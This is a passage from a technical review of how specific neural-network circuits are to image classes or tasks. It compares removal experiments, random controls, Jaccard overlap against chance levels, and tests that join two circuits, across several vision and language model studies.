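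*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports the opposite case, in which circuits have low faithfulness but a high removal score. The removal score is 1 minus the faithfulness of what remains after the circuit is removed, so a high score means heavy damage. In a standard vision transformer, neuron circuits from a basic discovery method had a faithfulness of 23.0%, slightly worse than the 24.9% for randomly chosen neurons. But their removal score was 95.2%, against 81.0% for random neurons. The method had found neurons that the model needed but that were not enough on their own.

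### A removal table for language models

Li and Subramani have the fullest removal experiment among these studies, but it is on language models. Nothing in it measures an image class. The role of classes goes to six tasks:

- Addition: adding two-digit numbers.
- Boolean Logic: working out whether a logical expression is true or false.
- IOI (indirect object identification): completing a sentence with the right one of two names.
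- CopyColors MCQA: answering a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object described in a passage.
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge: answering multiple-choice science exam questions at two levels of difficulty.

For each task, Li and Subramani ran 1,000 prompts through five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They scored each model's parts on every prompt with EAP-IG, the gradient method that Żukowska and colleagues used as a baseline, and separately with relevance patching (RelP), which uses a different rule for passing importance back through the layers. In the main experiments, the top 10% of parts formed the circuit for a prompt, and the task's circuit included every part that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits. They set each task's circuit to zero in turn and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts from every task.

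Their specificity gap compares losses within each column of the table. For each task, it is the loss when the task's own circuit is removed, minus the mean loss when each of the other circuits is removed instead. Its mean over all tasks equals that of the row version.

They built the circuits from whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and from individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. For one model, Gemma-2-2B, they also used features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. The table gives the EAP-IG results for that model, with gaps as a percentage of each task's accuracy before removal.

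| Parts used | Number in the model | Average circuit size | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole components | 234 | about 23 | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 2,242 | 29.7% |
| Features | 425,984 | 226 | 28.3% |

The near-zero gap for whole components is almost inevitable in Gemma-2-2B. The model has 26 MLP blocks and a typical circuit contains about 22 of them, so removing any task's circuit removes most of the MLP blocks. This can't be the whole explanation, because most circuits in the Llama and Qwen models contain more heads than MLP blocks, and the EAP-IG gaps there were still only −0.6 to 2.7 percentage points.

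Across all five models, the mean gap for whole components was 0.7 points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP, compared with 29.4 and 26.8 for neurons. Li and Subramani repeated the test with average activations instead of zeros and found gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons, so the conclusion doesn't depend on zeroing.

Boolean Logic and IOI are exceptions to the pattern in Gemma-2-2B, with no gap for any kind of part. Boolean Logic questions have two possible answers, and the model got only 51% right. It was practically guessing, so removing a circuit could hardly lower its accuracy.

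The model answered every example of the indirect object identification (IOI) task correctly, and still did after Li and Subramani removed the 256 features in the task's circuit. But removing the top features for each sentence lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, cutting its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. A circuit for the crocodile class could fail in the same way if the network recognised some crocodiles by their jaws and others by their backs, and circuit discovery kept only the features that most of the photographs shared.

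On the other four tasks, the neuron circuits were clearly specific but not exclusive. When each task's own circuit was removed, Addition lost all of its accuracy and the other three tasks lost between 55% and 72% of theirs. When another task's circuit was removed, these four still lost between 26% and 31% on average. Some of this loss probably comes from the two ARC tasks, which use questions from the same benchmark and could depend on many of the same neurons.

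Circuits made of smaller parts were more specific but less consistent. With EAP-IG, the components in a task's circuit made up a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single prompt, compared with 3.9% for neurons. When single-prompt circuits kept 30% of the neurons instead of 10%, the mean neuron gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP.

A specificity gap therefore describes circuits of a certain size made of a certain kind of part, not the network as a whole. This matters for image models because Vi-CD selects connections between whole heads and MLP blocks, while Anani and colleagues select single channels. The language results suggest that finer parts will give more specific class circuits, but only a removal test on images can establish whether they do.

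### Blocking a circuit in an image model

The CatFish experiment by Rajaram and colleagues comes closest to a removal table for image circuits. A full table would have ten rows, one for each blocked ingredient, and 20 columns, one for each label. The researchers instead combined the labels into two groups. Accuracy fell for labels that contain the blocked ingredient and rose slightly for the rest.

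The blocking method, which they call edge pruning, makes it easier for a circuit to look specific.

1. Run the network normally and save all its activations.
2. Set the circuit's neurons in its first layer to zero and compute the next layer.
3. In that next layer, give every neuron outside the circuit its saved value back.
4. Run the rest of the network from there.

Suppose a fur neuron in the first layer feeds both a tabby neuron inside the circuit and a dog neuron outside it. Step 2 removes the fur neuron's input to both, but step 3 restores the dog neuron. Recognition of dogs through the dog neuron therefore can't suffer, even if the fur neuron is useful for many classes. The experiment is good evidence that the tabby information passes through the circuit. It is weaker evidence that other classes could be recognized without the circuit's neurons, because testing that would require switching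 those neurons off and letting the damage spread.

Rajaram and colleagues also tested their general car circuit in an ordinary ImageNet network. They replaced the activity along its paths with activity from a picture of a banana and measured how much the model's output changed on sports-car images. The output changed more than it did for circuits found by the alternative methods. The test used no images from other classes, so it fills in only one entry of the table.

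### Steering along a circuit

Żukowska and colleagues intervene more gently. To protect OpenCLIP from misleading words written on a picture, they first found a circuit for each attack word. They then took pictures with and without the word and computed the average difference in normalised activations at each component of the circuit. This difference is a direction v that represents the added text. When the model runs, they change each component's output h at every patch of the picture:

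c = ⟨h, v⟩ / (‖v‖² + ε)

h_new = h − α × max(c, 0) × v

Here c measures how much of v is present in h, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and α sets the strength. If h has no component along v, or a negative one, h doesn't change. The method subtracts only this direction from the component's output, so other classes can still use the same connections. Small side effects are therefore desirable when editing a model, but they don't show that other classes don't depend on the circuit.

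With one large word on the picture, the share of pictures that the model labelled with that word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. With many small words, the attack's success fell from 39.4% to 1.6% and clean accuracy from 57.1% to 55.7%. Żukowska and colleagues report these averages over 13 attack words at the intervention strength where the attack's success had dropped by 90%, so the size of that drop was essentially fixed in advance. The informative result is that clean accuracy fell by little more than a percentage point.

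Even that loss of accuracy is uncertain, because each evaluation used a random batch of pictures. For the word "orange" in large letters, clean accuracy rose from 56.1% to 58.0%. A loss of 1.2 points could be spread across many classes, or it could come from 12 of 1,000 equally common classes falling from perfect accuracy to zero. An obvious next step would be to check whether suppressing the written word "orange" makes the model worse at recognising real oranges.

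*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes removing a misleading feature from the circuit for each of seven ImageNet classes, such as graffiti in the circuit for "freight car". The model got better at telling real examples of the class from pictures that contained only the misleading feature, with the mean AUC rising from 0.854 to 0.904. Overall accuracy went from 84.9% to 84.8%, but that figure could hide a considerable loss in a few classes.

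### Size-matched random controls

Any large enough removal will do damage, so a researcher has to know how much of it is due to the particular circuit. A size-matched random control repeats the intervention on the same number of randomly chosen parts. Żukowska and colleagues used this control in their experiment with weapon circuits and manipulated captions. Before steering, the model picked manipulated captions 11.68% of the time.

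| Circuit | Rate after steering along the circuit | Rate after steering along random connections |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifle | 5.15% | 9.09% |
| Revolver | 5.69% | 9.23% |
| Rifle | 4.86% | 8.79% |

Random connections produce about two fifths of the reduction of 6 to 7 points. The remaining 3.5 to 4 points come from choosing the circuit's connections over others. Without the random column, a reader would credit the circuits with the whole reduction.

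The random control used the same steering procedure, which subtracts a danger-related direction wherever it is applied. That could explain why random connections worked as well as they did. The comparison tests whether the location matters. Steering the weapon circuits along random directions would also test whether the direction matters. Ordinary retrieval stayed about as good with random connections as with the circuits, so it doesn't distinguish the two conditions.

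Random parts can come from the whole model or only from outside the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues tried both against attacks that use written words. Connections drawn from the whole model weakened the attack somewhat, while those from outside the circuit had little useful effect, and strong steering up to the middle layers made the attack more successful. Part of this difference is expected, because a draw from the whole model includes some of the circuit by chance. For a circuit with K = 0.34, a random set of the same size contains 34% of the circuit on average.

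Drawing controls only from outside the circuit avoids this overlap but doesn't work for large circuits. The uncertified relevance circuits of Anani and colleagues keep 70% of the channels, so the remaining 30% can't supply a control of equal size. Li and Subramani draw controls from outside the circuit with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, but this is impossible for a Gemma-2-2B circuit that contains 22 of the 26 MLP blocks, because only four remain. This problem affects their measure of whether a circuit matters for its own task, but not the specificity gap, which involves no random parts.

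The damage from removing random parts varies so much between experiments that each experiment needs to measure it. In the CatFish experiment, blocking random neurons had a negligible effect. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, random sets of features reached removal scores of 78% to 90% on three vision transformers. The discovered circuits scored over 99%, which is far less impressive when compared with the random scores.

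Removing random parts is a weak comparison, since many of them may be inactive on the test pictures. Removing another class's circuit is a stronger one, because that circuit can be the same size and consists of parts that a discovery method selected as important for something. If removing the zebra circuit hurts crocodiles as much as removing the crocodile circuit does, the crocodile circuit isn't specific, even if both do far more damage than removing random channels. The off-diagonal entries of the removal table provide this comparison.

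The main image studies here don't include such a table for circuits found in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Rajaram and colleagues report results for two groups of specially constructed labels, Żukowska and colleagues report overall accuracy after steering, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measures the effect of removal only on the target class. With 50 validation images per class, removing each of 100 circuits and testing all 100 classes would take only 500,000 passes through the network, a tenth of the number estimated earlier for the off-target accuracy curves.

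## Overlap between circuits and what happens when they are combined

Overlap is the easiest evidence about specificity to obtain, because comparing the lists of parts in two finished circuits doesn't require running the network. If the crocodile and umbrella circuits consist of nearly the same channels, neither is likely to be specific to its class. Having few channels in common is much weaker evidence that they are specific.

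### Overlap and its chance level

The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the shared parts as a fraction of all the parts in either circuit:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. It is 0 for circuits with nothing in common and 1 for identical circuits. Two circuits of 100 parts that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33, even though each shares half its parts with the other. For circuits of equal size with an overlap of J, the fraction of each circuit's parts that is shared is 2J/(1 + J).

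Even random circuits overlap. Suppose two circuits each keep a random fraction K of a network's components. A given component is in both with probability K² and in at least one with probability 2K − K², so the expected overlap is about

K² / (2K − K²) = K / (2 − K)

| Circuits | Size (K) | Chance overlap | Lowest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vi-CD on ViT-B, at 10% of connections | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
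| Certified relevance circuits | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Andrade and Konkle, average circuit | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Uncertified relevance circuits | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

An overlap of 0.5 would be much higher than that of random circuits for two certified relevance circuits, but slightly lower for two uncertified ones. The last column applies when K is above one half, because two circuits that large must share a fraction of at least 2K − 1 of all components.

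Two circuits of different sizes have a chance overlap of K₁K₂/(K₁ + K₂ − K₁K₂). Their overlap can be at most the smaller size divided by the larger, which occurs when one circuit lies entirely inside the other.

These formulas assume that every component is equally likely to enter a circuit. Suppose a discovery method instead picks at random from the same fifth of the connections every time. Two circuits with K = 0.10 would each contain half of that fifth and would overlap by 0.33 on average, instead of 0.05. The excess might arise only because the method selects, for example, MLP blocks more often than attention heads. A stricter baseline therefore uses random circuits with the same number of components of each type in each layer as the discovered circuits.

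### How much a class overlaps with itself

Repeated runs rarely produce identical circuits for the same class, so the overlap between runs is the realistic upper reference point. Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times per class, each time on a different sample of 128 photographs. Circuits for the same class overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8, so two circuits of equal size would share about 75% to 89% of their connections.

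Without this reference point, a reader could easily mistake noise for specificity. An overlap of 0.65 between a Pembroke circuit and a Cardigan circuit would not by itself show that each has substantial parts of its own, because two Pembroke circuits could overlap just as little.

Part of each circuit is stable across runs. Pooled over the ten Imagenette classes, 34.5% of the connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. This is probably a percentage of the connections that appeared in at least one run, because a third of all the connections in the model would be far more than Vi-CD's sparsest circuits contain. Connections that start at attention heads were the least stable, and most appeared in fewer than half of the runs.

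The overlap also depends on the number of photographs. Żukowska and colleagues repeated the test with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 photographs per run, and the same-class overlap rose at every step. A comparison between classes therefore needs, as its reference, the same-class overlap measured with the same number of photographs. Otherwise, small samples will make any two classes look distinct.

The certified circuits had much higher same-class overlap because their test was easier. Every certification run used the same photographs, whereas Vi-CD used a new sample each time.

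The two reference points can be combined in one number, much as the faithfulness formula combines the empty model and the full model:

relative overlap = (J − J_chance) / (J_same − J_chance)

Here J is the overlap between circuits for two different classes, J_chance is the overlap expected by chance given their sizes, and J_same is the overlap between repeated runs for one class. A value of 0 means that the two classes' circuits overlap only as much as random ones would, and 1 means that they overlap as much as two runs for a single class. This isn't a standard measure, but it makes overlaps comparable between circuits of very different sizes.

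### Which classes share connections

In OpenCLIP, the circuits for Pembroke and Cardigan corgis overlapped with each other much more than with the circuits for revolvers or tench (a fish). The revolver circuit was closest to the circuits for rifles and assault rifles and had little in common with the animal circuits. Żukowska and colleagues conclude that the model reuses pathways for related classes.

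This ordering is good evidence that Vi-CD's circuits reflect something about the classes, since a method that returned the same generic connections every time would not produce it. But it doesn't measure how specific any circuit is, because related pairs could rank above unrelated pairs whether the unrelated pairs shared 10% or 90% of their connections.

Circuit size may also explain part of the distance between the corgi and tench circuits. In OpenCLIP, the pruning threshold was 0.0010 for tench, more than twice the 0.00046 for the corgis, and a higher threshold lets Vi-CD delete more connections. If the tench circuit were half the size of a corgi circuit, their overlap couldn't exceed 0.5 even if the corgi circuit contained every tench connection. Dividing the shared connections by the size of the smaller circuit would avoid this problem, though the overlap expected by chance would then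 equal the K of the larger circuit.

Andrade and Konkle compared all 499,500 pairs of their 1,000 AlexNet circuits. Most pairs were highly similar, but some categories had circuits that were largely separate from others. They call the result a "semi-modular" code with a lot of structured sharing.

The circuits varied widely in size, with an average K of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Two circuits one standard deviation below the average would overlap by 0.24 by chance, and two circuits one standard deviation above it would overlap by 0.55. If one circuit is of the smaller size and the other of the larger, their overlap can't exceed 0.54. Some pairs may therefore appear separable just because their circuits are small, or similar because their circuits are large.

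About 96% of AlexNet's weights are in the fully connected layers near the output. If the comparison pooled all the weights, the high similarity is more telling, because it mostly reflects sharing in the part of the network where classes should be easiest to separate. Measuring overlap in each layer separately would be more useful. Andrade and Konkle mention a theory of vision in which the routes for different categories become more separable from one stage to the next, which predicts that overlap should fall with depth.

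Żukowska and colleagues also looked for the connections that a model needs to tell two classes apart. For each pair of Imagenette classes, they ran circuit discovery on an equal mix of photographs from both, with eight random seeds. They sorted the connections in each resulting circuit by whether they had also appeared in circuits for the first class, the second, both or neither. For every pair, the largest group was the connections that had appeared in circuits for both classes.

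A connection counted as belonging to a class if it appeared in any run for that class. This inflates the shared group, because more marginal connections appear at least once for both classes as the number of runs grows. Counting only the connections that appear in most runs for a class would give a fairer split between shared and class-specific connections.

Even if the two classes did share most of their connections, they might not use the same features. In ViT-B, a single Vi-CD connection carries 768 numbers for each image patch, so the same connection could carry evidence of fins for a tench and of a steeple for a church. Overlap between such coarse parts can hide specialisation, as removing whole components did in language models.

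### Joining two class circuits

Żukowska and colleagues joined pairs of class circuits to see whether the combined circuit could tell the two classes apart. They used OpenCLIP and the ten Imagenette classes, with 20 circuits per class, and kept only circuits that retained more than 80% accuracy on their own class. For each of the 45 class pairs, they formed eight unions, each containing every connection in either circuit. They ran each union on photographs of both classes, without further training, and compared it with random circuits of similar size.

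Unlike scoring each circuit on its own class, this tests discrimination. To see why, suppose a simple additive model in which the tench circuit adds some amount to the tench logit, the church circuit adds some amount to the church logit, the union adds both, and all other logits are zero.

| Tench circuit adds | Church circuit adds | Accuracy of each on its own class | Accuracy of the union |
|---|---|---|---|
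| 3 on tench, 0 on churches | 3 on churches, 0 on tench | 100% | 100% |
| 3 on every picture | 2 on every picture | 100% | 50% |
| 2 on every picture | 3 on churches, 0 on tench | 100% | 100% |

All six circuits look perfect when tested separately. But each circuit in the second row gives the same answer for every picture, and their union labels every picture a tench and is right only half the time. A low score on the union test would therefore reveal this bias, which raises target accuracy.

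The third row shows a weakness of the test. The tench circuit has no information about fish, but it provides a default answer that the church circuit overrides when it detects a church. Testing every pair helps, because two circuits that each always give the same answer will fail when combined. But one uninformative circuit among ten could still pass if the other nine are good.

Always naming the same one of the two classes scores 50% on an even mix of them, so a union has to score well above that. Random circuits are a weaker baseline. In their pairwise experiments, Żukowska and colleagues score OpenCLIP against all 1,000 ImageNet labels, so a random circuit that garbles the signal could score close to zero, and a union could score far higher than that while doing no better than a constant answer.

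Żukowska and colleagues plot the accuracies but do not state them in the text. They conclude that unions of class circuits support classification between two classes, and they take this as a sign that the model's mechanisms are separable rather than entangled.

The success of the unions is evidence against the circuits all giving constant answers, but it is weak evidence for separable mechanisms. The tench circuit might already recognise churches by itself, in which case adding the church circuit would contribute nothing. The large number of connections that appear for both classes makes this plausible. Running the tench circuit alone on the church photographs would test it. The union test supports separability only if the tench circuit fails on churches and the union succeeds.

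A combined circuit is also larger than either of its parts, and it may recognise more classes for that reason alone. The union of two circuits of size K with overlap J has size 2K/(1 + J), so two circuits with K = 0.10 and J = 0.3 combine into one with K = 0.15. A union of two tench circuits from different runs would be a better control than random connections, because its connections matter for recognising tench. If adding the church circuit is what allows the combined circuit to recognise churches, the union of two tench circuits should still fail on them.

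Joining circuits can also create routes that neither circuit had. If one circuit contains the connection from component u to component v, and the other contains the connection from v to w, only the union lets a signal pass from u through v to w. The new routes can raise the union's accuracy above what one would predict from the two circuits, or interfere with the old routes and lower it. The additive model ignores these effects.

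The ten classes also make the test easy. Jeremy Howard assembled Imagenette from easily classified categories, including a fish, a church, a golf ball and a parachute. Żukowska and colleagues also have circuits for both corgi classes and for three sizes of poodle. If a union could separate a toy poodle from a miniature poodle, that would be much better evidence of how much class-specific information the circuits contain.

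### Different circuits with the same answers

Two circuits can have no parts in common and still behave identically on every test image. The teeth and scales pathways from the earlier example do so if every crocodile in the test set shows both features and no other image shows either. Adding a photograph of a crocodile-skin handbag, which has scales but no teeth, would reveal the difference.

Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in tiny networks trained on logical functions. They found many that made no errors, and the number grew rapidly with the size of the network. A search that returns one circuit does not show how many others would have passed the same test.

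In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their main task is copying. The prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. They made four versions of this same task with words of different frequency in the training data, from rare to very common, and a control version with a natural mixture.

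They used ACDC, the method that Vi-CD adapts to images, to extract three circuits per version in each model, 75 in all. In every model, circuits for the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits for different bands. The differences were small, between 0.013 and 0.032, but statistically reliable. A researcher who looked only at structure could conclude that the models have partly separate circuits for rare and common words.

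To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the connections that all five versions had in common. They added the connections found for only one version and measured how much accuracy improved, both on that version and on the other four:

transfer efficiency = (mean gain on the other versions) / (gain on the version's own inputs)

In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own version and by 73.3 points on the others. The ratio of the second gain to the first, called transfer efficiency, was 97%, and the lowest value in any model was 81%. The ratio would be near 0 if the connections did a special job for rare words, because they would then help little with common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

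They also checked that their procedure could detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, and the first token of the prompt sets which rule applies. Under one rule the model copies a token from the prompt, and under the other it recalls an answer from a memorised table. They kept the six models in which disabling attention heads impaired only copying and disabling MLP blocks impaired only recall.

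The table compares this control with the smallest and largest copying models. The chance overlaps for the copying models and all relative overlaps are calculated from the published averages.

| Comparison | Same condition | Different conditions | Chance | Relative overlap | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, 70M parameters | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 | 95% | 81% |
| Word frequency, 1.4B parameters | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 | 95% | 97% |
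| Copying and recall | 0.789 | 0.211 | 0.14 | 11% | −6% |

Raw overlaps between circuits for different conditions are misleading unless they are compared with the overlap between circuits for the same condition. In the largest copying model, the overlap between conditions is 0.366, which is little evidence of separate circuits because two circuits for the same condition overlap by only 0.385. In the control, an overlap of 0.211 does indicate separate mechanisms, because repeated runs for the same rule overlap by as much as 0.789.

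The relative overlap is correct in both cases, so structural evidence is more reliable than people usually assume when both reference points are available. But two kinds of task are too few to validate the measure, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that overlap and transfer were almost uncorrelated within each model. They recommend running circuits on each other's inputs before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

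The equivalent test for class circuits is to run the crocodile circuit on zebras and the zebra circuit on crocodiles, which is how off-target accuracy is measured. If two circuits with little overlap each recognised the other's class, their structural difference would not reflect a difference in function, as with the circuits for rare and common words. Some difference between class circuits must be real, because a crocodile circuit has to raise the crocodile logit and a zebra circuit the zebra logit. The copying task did not require any such difference, so its results may exaggerate how much of the structure in image circuits is noise.

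Size affects this test too. In the largest copying model, circuits for rarer words were bigger than those for common words. They reached 92% accuracy on common words, while the circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. In the second task, making a verb agree with its subject, circuit sizes did not differ consistently, and the advantage reversed in four of the five models. If a large crocodile circuit recognises zebras but a small zebra circuit doesn't recognise crocodiles, the reason may simply be that the crocodile circuit has more parts.

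Results also depend on whether a circuit consists of connections or whole components. Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the same shared core of connections both with only the selected connections kept and with every outgoing connection kept for any component that had at least one selected. Keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. Circuits made of channels, like those of Anani and colleagues, always keep all of a channel's outgoing connections within the later layers, so they may recognise more classes than a connection circuit that passes through the same channels.

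### The part that several circuits share

If the crocodile and zebra circuits share most of their channels, one can also run the shared channels alone. How much these channels can do depends strongly on how strictly one defines "shared".

In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying models, the strict core, meaning the connections found in all five versions, recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five versions closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit. A larger network has more alternative routes, so any single connection is more likely to be missing from one of the five versions even when the computation is the same. Therefore, even if the strict intersection of many class circuits fails on every class, the classes may still have a lot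 in common.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) compares two circuits for the same task in two settings, in a language model with 13 billion parameters. Each circuit contains about 0.04% of the model's connections. The connections they share make up 62.7% of the sparser circuit, whereas two random circuits of this size would share about 0.04% of their connections. The Jaccard overlap is therefore at most 0.46, which is modest but far above the 0.0002 expected by chance. The shared connections alone also performed the task significantly better than chance.

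To test specificity in an image model, a researcher could collect the channels that appear in most of 100 class circuits and run them alone on all 100 classes. If they classified most images correctly, most of the circuits' accuracy would come from general-purpose features. If accuracy was low, and adding the remaining channels from the crocodile circuit restored it only for crocodiles, those channels would be good candidates for the class-specific part of that circuit. This is the transfer test of Bayat Makou and colleagues, with classes in place of word frequencies.

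Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (ICML 2026), intersect circuits for the same class, such as "rabbit", from two different vision models. The two models have different channels, so the researchers train a set of shared features that can describe the activity of both models across their layers. They then prune each model's circuit for the class and take the features that remain in both.

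The intersection of the two models' circuits usually has a few hundred features and produces 89% to 98% of the full circuit's classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features are present in both models but belong to only one model's circuit. The study attributes this to the models giving different weight to the same concepts.

The result is good evidence that different models recognise a class in similar ways, but not that the features they share are specific to that class. Edges and fur are among the features two models are most likely to share, so an intersection across models should keep them, as certification across photographs does. The abstract reports no accuracy or false-alarm rate on non-target images, so as far as we can tell, the 89% to 98% measures only how well the intersection recognises its own class.

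Thasarathan and colleagues also transferred a class from one model to the other without training the receiving model further. This could become a strong test of what a class circuit contains, because the receiving model would have to label rabbits correctly while still recognising everything else. The useful measurements would be how often it then labels hares as rabbits and how much accuracy it loses on its other classes.
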